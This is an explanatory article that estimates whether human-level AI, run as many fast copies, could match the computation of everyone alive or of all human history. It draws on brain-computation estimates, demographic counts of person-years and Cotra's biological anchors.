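# Could human-level AI, run fast or in many copies, match the collective computation of human civilisation?

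## What is being compared when AI is set against all of humanity?

Human-level AI is a hypothetical computer system that could do the cognitive work of a capable person in nearly all fields. It would be software, so its owner could run many copies, perhaps each faster than a person thinks. Forecasters ask whether AI no cleverer than a person could, through numbers and speed alone, do as much thinking as everyone now alive, or as much as everyone who has ever lived.

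The question reflects a belief that human brain power limits how quickly civilisation develops. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that it is arguably the main limit. Adding more brain power is slow, because raising and educating a researcher takes about twenty-five years. If one company's computers could do as much thinking as a country or the whole species, the number of people would no longer limit progress, at least in work where thinking is scarce.

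*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, roughly estimates how many copies of an AI model could be run in future by multiplying three trends of the past decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give growth of a little over elevenfold a year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. Ten more years at that pace would give a factor of ten billion, so for every copy of a model that today's hardware can run, there could be more copies than there are people. This estimate assumes that the model stays the same. Better systems may need far more computation per copy, which would reduce the number of copies accordingly.

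### Computation, models and copies

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. One Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in very large numbers, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI. Running for a full day, it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

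A language model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output the model gives for any input. In training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts what comes next and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The text is split into tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. After training, the developer puts the model to use, a stage known as inference. The model then processes tokens and generates new ones, which takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses.

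Training produces one file, which any number of suitable machines can load. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) predicted that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and training the second very little, because the contents of memory are easy to transfer between machines. People can't copy knowledge this way, so every new physicist has to learn calculus from scratch. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can also copy an AI system's memory state, so that a thousand new copies begin with everything the original has experienced.

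Training a model also takes far more hardware than running a single copy of it. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies at once. The number of copies depends on the size of the model and how much computation each copy does.

### The rate of living people and the total of history

Comparisons between AI and humanity use two benchmarks. The first is the rate at which everyone now alive thinks, and the second is the total thinking that people have done since the species began. Expressing the rate in FLOP/s and the total in FLOP requires an assumption about how much computing power would do the work of one brain. A common middle estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s.

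An example shows why the difference between rate and total matters. Suppose an engineering company has employed 100 people for 100 years. Its rate is 100 person-years of work per year and its total is 10,000 person-years. A rival that opens with 100 staff matches the rate immediately, but after a year its total is about one per cent of the old firm's. A rival with 1,000 staff has ten times the rate but still needs about eleven years to match the total, because the old firm keeps working. A third company that hires a million people for four days does nearly 11,000 person-years of work, more than the old firm has done in its history, but its rate then falls to zero.

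A claim that some data centre "thinks as much as humanity" can involve the same confusion, because it could refer to everyone alive now or to everyone who has ever lived. Living people get through about eight billion person-years every year, and past lives add up to some hundreds of times that. An AI system that kept pace with living people would need centuries to match history. One that matched history in a single day would, for that day, be working at something like a hundred thousand times humanity's present rate, so mistaking either claim for the other leads to an error of several orders of magnitude.

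### More copies or faster copies

The usual terms for ways of outdoing human minds come from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes its three definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

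The question assumes that the AI thinks at human level, so only the number of copies and their speed can vary. A forecaster can reach the same total with many slower copies or fewer faster ones. The three systems below each do a million person-years of thinking per year, or a million human-equivalents. They differ in serial speed, meaning how fast one copy gets through steps that must be done in order.

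| Copies | Speed of each, relative to a person | Time for a million separate one-year tasks | Time for one task of ten years' steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1× | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 100× | 1 year | about 5 weeks |
| 1 | 1,000,000× | 1 year | about 5 minutes |

The three are equal on work that splits cleanly, but a faster system does better on work that does not, even before counting the time a million copies would spend sharing their findings. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, also concludes that a fast mind should manage anything a comparable crowd can. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The notes allow that a group might still have an advantage because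 its members have different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single model would have less of that advantage than a human group, since they all start from the same parameters.

Bostrom, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), considers emulated brains running at extreme speeds. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulated brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but a teacup falling from a friend's hand would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, makes the point more generally in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, their interaction stays the same but happens sooner. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason longer about each observation but does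 not get more observations. An agent sped up a million-fold could therefore prove theorems a million times faster, but would still have to wait just as long for bacteria to grow.

### How the yardstick grew

In a 1985 essay, Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, compared machines with a whole profession. The essay lists AI milestones A to G. Milestone E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the areas its designers chose. Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the entire computer science community, and G has many times that capacity. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people drove computer science forward, and expected ten thousand duplicates of the first E machine to follow within little more than ten years.

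The step from F to G rests on two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation means that money buys artificial researchers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A (about 0.173) so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and the squared term makes c reach infinity in a finite time. With R at 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices, that takes 4.6 years. With R at 0.01 it takes 21.5 years, less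 than five times as long for a hundredth of the spending. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead estimated hundredfold growth in about eleven years at the middle level of spending.

The second equation is the weak point. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites economists' finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the industry used far more labour and capital. Solomonoff's equation implies that this extra effort should have made chips improve much faster. In an afterthought to the essay, however, Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the capacity of n people would be worth much more than n scientists, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while scientists have to rely on talk.

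Whether a group counts as a superintelligence depends on the definition, and the definitions have changed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 Bostrom's definition included collectives, but it set a standard that no existing company meets.

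The best-known phrase for the idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the country as 50 million people who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. That is equivalent to 500 million humans, about a sixteenth of the people alive, so "country" describes its size well. Amodei's country is formidable because it combines all three of Bostrom's forms, including quality. A comparison of human-level AI with humanity has to leave quality out.

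Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that beats large, organised groups of human experts at virtually every task. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. The system must reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is limited to 2010 because people with newer tools might first build a superintelligence and then hand it the task.

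Measured in person-years, DeepMind's test sets a low bar. Tens of thousands of people working for ten years is between 100,000 and 900,000 person-years, which the world's population lives through in seven minutes to an hour. The test is hard because it requires expertise and coordination. Very little of humanity's thinking goes into any one problem, so AI could pass the test while doing far less computation than humanity does, and matching humanity's computation would not guarantee a pass.

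### What "human-level" assumes

Counting copies as people assumes that a copy can stand in for a person, but writers differ on how capable that person is. Genewein and colleagues define human-level as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, while Amodei's geniuses are far more capable. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds no agreed definition in the field and argues that each candidate depends on a judgement about which abilities matter. OpenAI's charter, for instance, counts economically valuable work. Some researchers leave out physical tasks, while others would require a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Whether physical tasks count affects any comparison with humanity, because eight billion people do a great deal of their thinking while cooking, driving and nursing, and a system that works only through a screen can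 replace only part of humanity's thinking.

Today's AI systems do not match any single level of human ability. Among recent results, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about how the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few people could do the first, and no one person could do the second by hand in that time. They still judge current models not general enough to count as human-level, because their abilities remain uneven across tasks. This unevenness matters more for a million copies of a model than for one, because when one copy fails at a task the others often will too, while in a human population somebody else can usually do what one person cannot.

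## How much computation have human brains done?

Any FLOP figure for humanity's thinking comes from multiplying an estimate for one brain by the number of people alive or by the total years people have lived. The figure for one brain has to be estimated because brains do not run on floating-point operations and no instrument can measure how much computation they perform. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, while population records give the total years lived to within a factor of about two.

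Most forecasters borrow that estimate from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who wrote a report on the question for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

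Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to do a brain's work, which may be more than is necessary. He compares the exercise to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. If 100,000 bricks were enough for the old bridge, they will be enough for another, but a better design might use far fewer. The estimate also assumes that the computer has plenty of memory and can move data quickly, so a chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s would not necessarily do a brain's work.

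### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre that branches out to many other neurons, and at each junction, or synapse, it can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The arithmetic, as Carlsmith (2020) sets it out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, has two steps:

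10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per event covers the simplest models, in which a spike just makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The allowance of up to 100 FLOPs leaves room for complications such as computation within the branches that receive the signals.

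Counting by neurons gives the same range. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each. The upper figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations that tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this more detail than necessary. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives estimates within this range. Its simplest spiking model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1,000 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, would take nearly 10^17 FLOP/s in total.

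Brains also learn, and they send other signals through slowly spreading chemicals, cells other than neurons and local electric fields. Carlsmith accepts that these processes may matter but doubts that they add much to the total, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Learning adds more uncertainty than these other signals do, and some of the experts disagreed that the range covers it.

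More recent inputs barely change the count. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, assumes that neurons fire 0.7 times per second on average and uses the same range for the number of synapses. That gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, so 10^15 FLOP/s would allow between one and fourteen FLOP per event.

### Checks from vision, physics and communication

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. A whole brain is between a thousand and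 a million times bigger than a retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain from Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 from the neural networks. These estimates span eight orders of magnitude, too wide a range to be very informative. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computation than the task needs.

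An estimate based on the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send, is narrower. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match them. Carlsmith's middle case multiplies this by 100, to allow for people being better at the task in 2020, and assumes that such recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The low and high cases are 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the adjustments "very made-up", so the agreement with the spike count is mild support at best.

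Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if it used the multiplier circuits of today's chips. This limit applies only to machines that do arithmetic as computers do, and a brain might not. Several experts were nevertheless confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than either figure.

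Carlsmith also sketched, without vetting, two estimates based on how fast the brain moves information. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain does so no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, which points to 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, used a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as one link, the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Supercomputers typically have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they can follow per second. A brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though there is no strong reason to expect evolution to have produced that ratio.

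The central figure of 10^15 therefore depends mostly on the spike count. Carlsmith also warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than most experts are.

### The case for less

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts Carlsmith's method in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) but argues that its inputs are too high. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15. The higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and from a calculation that assumes every neuron has thousands of synapses, when only some kinds do. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and one FLOP per synaptic event to 100.

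A further reduction comes from doing what the brain does instead of simulating it. A laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for computer chips, without imitating neurons. In a December 2025 update, Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful software copy of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while rougher copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

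Byrnes suggests a factor of perhaps 100 for this, "without justification", and so regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. One high-end gaming graphics card of 2022 can do about that much. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that such a card could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. Byrnes worries most that researchers might use brute force because they have missed some principle that the brain uses to save computation. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus for the computation that human-level AI would need was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than three thousand times Byrnes's limit.

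Byrnes originally guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. In June 2024, Byrnes raised that limit to 100 gigabytes because Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The estimate of computing power did not change.

Carlsmith also finds the arguments for less than 10^13 more persuasive than those for more than 10^17. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model may not need to represent each of them. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts and could never start over.

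### The case for more

Estimates are usually higher when they assume that more biological detail must be reproduced. Some researchers have trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, and using one such network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a human brain in software. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

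Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, even for a tiny brain. Researchers have studied the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for decades. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the human brain. However, most of the very high figures are for emulation, which is harder than human-level AI because it has to reproduce the brain's activity and not just do the brain's work.

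*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that a human brain performs between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 6.24 × 10^18 by a second method. The range assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires, with all 86 billion neurons firing 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, as fast as they physically can. Real neurons fire about once per second. At 0.7 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range.

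*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a central estimate of 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. According to Sharma, counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding the computation within neurons' branches and the slower chemical processes raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. The choice between 10^15 and 10^16 therefore depends mostly on what to count, and Sharma has no new measurements that would settle it.

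AI may also be less efficient than a brain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) takes 10^15 as the central figure for the brain but 10^16 for an AI that could transform the economy, because the AI designs of the time seemed less sophisticated than the brain.

### Everyone alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive, according to Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains together match a computer running at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or about 2.6 × 10^32 FLOP a year.

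The total is proportional to the brain estimate. Byrnes's upper limit makes it 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s, and Sharma's central figure makes it 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s. In *A Person of Compute*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, defines a person as 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the output of one dense rack of Nvidia chips. His "One Humanity" is then about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP/s. Hotz offers no neuroscience for his definition, and a casual choice of brain estimate can change the date at which computers match humanity, because an estimate twenty times higher requires more than four extra doublings of computation.

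### Everyone who has ever lived

The total computation done by human brains depends on the combined number of years that all people have lived. One way to count those years is to multiply the number of births by the average length of a life. The other is to add up the world's population year by year, so that a year with 100 million people alive adds 100 million person-years.

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born is 117 billion, from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates the population at various dates since 190,000 BC, assumes steady growth between them, and applies a birth rate to each period. It assumes 80 births a year per thousand people until 1 AD, about twice the rate in the highest-fertility countries today. PRB argues that humans needed such a high birth rate to survive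 because life expectancy was only about ten years.

In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) consider such short lives implausible. They use PRB's estimates of births but assume an average lifespan of about 35 years for early hunter-gatherers and about 26 for early farmers. Their total is 3.7 trillion person-years, including the years that people now alive have yet to live.

This mixture gives too high a total. In a population that is barely growing, the number of people alive equals the births per year times the average lifespan, so an estimate that assumes longer lives must also assume fewer births. PRB counts 46 billion births between 8000 BC and 1 AD. At 26 years each, they make 1.2 trillion person-years, which would require an average of 150 million people alive. But PRB's population figures rise from 5 million to 300 million, which averages about 72 million if growth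 was a constant percentage each year. Using the short lives that PRB's births imply, Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion person-years.

Adding up populations avoids the problem and gives lower totals. PRB's population figures add up to about 2.1 trillion person-years. *A timeline of human experience* arrives at 1.7 trillion by the same method, though it mentions another writer's figure of 3.2 trillion.

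If humans have lived about 3 trillion person-years in total, their brains have done about 9.5 × 10^34 FLOP, using the central estimate of the brain's computation. The present population would take about 370 years to live that many person-years. A total of 2 trillion fits the population record better and gives about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which the present population would match in about 240 years. Because the brain estimate is so rough, 10^35 FLOP is a reasonable round figure for either total.

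| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Everyone alive (FLOP/s) | History at 2 trillion person-years (FLOP) | History at 3 trillion person-years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^32 | 9.5 × 10^32 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^34 | 9.5 × 10^34 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^36 | 9.5 × 10^36 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's computation scales every figure in the table by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how many years people alive today would take to match the historical total. The estimate matters only for comparisons with AI. The totals include only what brains computed during people's lives, not any computation that might be attributed to the evolution that produced those brains.

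### Why infant mortality matters less than it seems

Estimates of how many people have ever been born vary widely, mainly because so many died as infants. *How many people have ever lived?* (Random Lives, 2026) estimates 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 54 to 83 billion. It found no documented population with a life expectancy as low as the one the Population Reference Bureau (PRB) assumes. It uses 24 years for farming societies, based on evidence such as Roman census papers from Egypt, which gives roughly half PRB's birth rate. Its prehistoric population figures are largely guesses by the AI model Claude, but the period before 10,000 BC adds only about 3 billion births.

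The new count has almost 50% fewer births than PRB's, but the two give similar totals for person-years. Dividing the births in the new count by its birth rates, and adding up populations since 1800, gives about 1.8 trillion person-years, compared with 2.1 trillion from PRB's populations. The totals are similar because the same population can have very different numbers of births. A constant population of 100 million has 8 million births a year if life expectancy is 12.5 years, and 4 million if it is 25 years, but it lives through 100 million person-years every year in both cases.

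Children who died in infancy are included in the number of people ever born, but they did very little of the total thinking. For most of history, perhaps half of all children died before the age of five. Even if half of the 66 billion people ever born died that young, living two years on average, they would account for less than 4% of all person-years. Leaving out everyone's childhood up to the age of fifteen would cut the total by something like a third, and leaving out sleep would remove about a third of what remained. Neither exclusion changes the order of magnitude much.

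### How much of this thinking built civilisation?

People have used most of this brain activity to see, move, talk and do everyday tasks. It is also spread across history very differently from discovery and invention. *A timeline of human experience* estimates that half of all person-years came before 1300 and only about a tenth in the last 25 years. If discovery and invention had been proportional to brain activity, half of the world's science and technology would date from before 1300. Less of it does, partly because later people could build on what earlier people had passed on.

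A narrower benchmark counts only research. Solomonoff used such a benchmark in 1985 when he compared machines with the few thousand creative people in computer science. UNESCO counted 7.8 million researchers worldwide in a 2015 report, according to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*. Asia Research News reports that UNESCO later found the number of scientists grew 13.7% between 2014 and 2018. If that growth of a little over 3% a year has continued, there are now about 12 million researchers.

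This is a count of full-time equivalents. Statisticians divide the hours someone spends on research by a normal working year, so two lecturers who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher (Our World in Data, 2025). The count includes the social sciences, humanities and arts as well as science and engineering.

If the number of researchers has always grown at a constant rate, the total researcher-years worked so far equal the current number of researchers divided by that rate. With 12 million researchers, annual growth of 3% gives 400 million researcher-years, and 5% gives 240 million. Real growth was uneven, so 300 million is only a rough estimate. The same assumption implies that people did half of all research within the last 14 to 23 years.

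Three hundred million working years of research, at 2,000 hours per year and 10^15 FLOP/s, come to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, almost 50,000 times less than the 10^35 FLOP for all human thinking. Fabiano and Clare estimate, very roughly, that people have spent 3 billion years drinking coffee, which is about 40 times the hours spent on research. Today's 12 million researchers, when they are all at work, perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 1/700 of the total for everyone alive.

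So the choice of benchmark changes the historical target by more than the gap between the low and high brain estimates. The research benchmark assumes that paid researchers produce the advances that matter. It counts almost none of the work of the farmers who domesticated wheat, self-taught inventors, or the engineers and technicians who turn results into working products. It also leaves out teachers and everyone who grew the researchers' food. Counting nine such people for every researcher would raise the total to 3 billion working years, still only a thousandth of the 3 trillion years that people have lived. The research benchmark also sets a higher standard for each AI copy, because an AI that matched only the median person, which is how Genewein and colleagues define human-level, might not be able to do a researcher's job.

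Even a researcher's brain uses part of its computation for things unrelated to research. Byrnes guesses that leaving out processing such as smell would cut the computation needed by a factor of about two, and adds a larger, uncertain factor because the human brain has barely evolved since science began. Byrnes also quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano suggesting that the reduction could be much greater. A program can beat any person at chess with less computing power than an insect's brain, and Christiano thought it conceivable that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would easily outdo people at it. If that turned out to be true, the FLOP performed by researchers' brains would greatly overstate what AI needs to match their work.

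## How much computation does it take to train a human-level system?

Before any AI system came close to human level, forecasters used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. They based some estimates on the development of a newborn's brain into a capable adult's, which takes two or three decades, and others on the evolution of the brain, which took hundreds of millions of years. The two kinds of estimate differ by a factor of about 10^17, and the 10^35 FLOP of all human thinking so far falls between them. Companies have since trained models capable enough to test some of the estimates.

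### Carey's milestones

In 2018 OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out which biological milestones this growth would pass if it continued.

The first milestone was the computation needed to simulate a human brain through an eighteen-year childhood. With that much computation, an AI that learned as efficiently as a brain, with similar built-in knowledge and experience, should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can. Carey assumed 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, which gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

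AI systems usually need more practice than people do, so the second milestone was based on slower learning. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing only against itself, needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play. Simulating a brain for that long would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP at 10^18 FLOP/s, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

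The third milestone was simulating the evolution of nervous systems. Carey took the figures from a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who assumed 10^25 neurons, each simulated at between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, for a billion years. The total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Carey expected human-level AI to need far less, because human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm that evolution had to find by trial and error.

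Carey also predicted that growth at this pace would have to end within ten years, because a single experiment would soon cost 1% of American GDP. Growth did slow, and if the doubling had continued at that pace, the largest run would now use more than 10^32 FLOP, over 100,000 times the actual figure.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimates of this kind in 2020. They give the computation needed, using 2020 training methods, to train a "transformative" model, one that might raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. Each estimate starts from a biological quantity, called an anchor.

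The lowest anchor is one human lifetime. An intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra doubted that AI would learn so efficiently and, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the figure by 1,000. She also gave less weight to the lowest values, which raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP. DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million. She reasoned that if a slightly larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for one already.

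Cotra put more weight on a group of estimates that combine the brain's computing power with the way neural networks had learned up to 2020. They use this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The first term is 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the central brain estimate. The number of examples rises with the number of parameters. Cotra estimated around 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The middle term, the "effective horizon", is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while a model learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for years.

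The formula gives about 10^31 FLOP for a typical horizon of 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 for about nine hours, and 10^38 for a year. Most jobs mix quick skills with slow ones, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra illustrates this with a model in which a fixed share of the training goes to skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

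The genome anchor starts from the size of the human genome, which contains only about 750 megabytes of information. Evolution worked on this compact description instead of setting each of the brain's connections separately. If researchers could find an equally compact one, they would need to tune under a billion parameters, and training would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP even with a horizon of years. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. By the same reasoning, a mouse-sized system that learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

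The highest anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as the average. About 10^21 of them, each performing some 10,000 FLOP/s, make 10^25 FLOP/s in total, which gives:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

On these figures, everyone now alive does slightly less computation than the world's nematodes.

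The total for human history, 10^35 FLOP, is a millionth of the evolutionary total and a hundred billion times the total for one lifetime. Its closeness to the estimate with a nine-hour horizon is a coincidence. Evolution produced a brain that can learn, and a lifetime of learning turns that brain into one educated adult. None of the anchors measures the thinking done by earlier generations, which produced most of what that adult can be taught.

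### Do biological totals constrain AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no help in estimating the other. In his view, the computation an AI needs falls as its designers understand the problem better. He compared this with energy use, since a brain runs on about 20 watts but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive in the year that a large computer first runs on 20 watts.

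A biological total can serve as an upper bound even if it is a poor best guess, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so people who have some should need less computation. Cotra thought it very likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. The objection is stronger against the lower anchors, which depend on adjustments such as the arbitrary factor of 1,000.

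The ceiling of 10^41 FLOP may be too low. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has objected that it covers the animals' neurons but not their surroundings. A worm evolves by crawling through soil, finding food and avoiding predators, and a simulation would have to compute all of these. Cotra, writing about long training tasks in general, expected an environment to need much less computation than the model acting in it. That is reasonable for a huge model playing a video game, but doubtful for a worm whose whole nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s, since simulating even a thimbleful of wet soil could take far more. On the other hand, researchers could reduce the computation needed by using smaller populations and clearer measures of success than nature did. Cotra deliberately left out these savings to make up for things the estimate might have missed.

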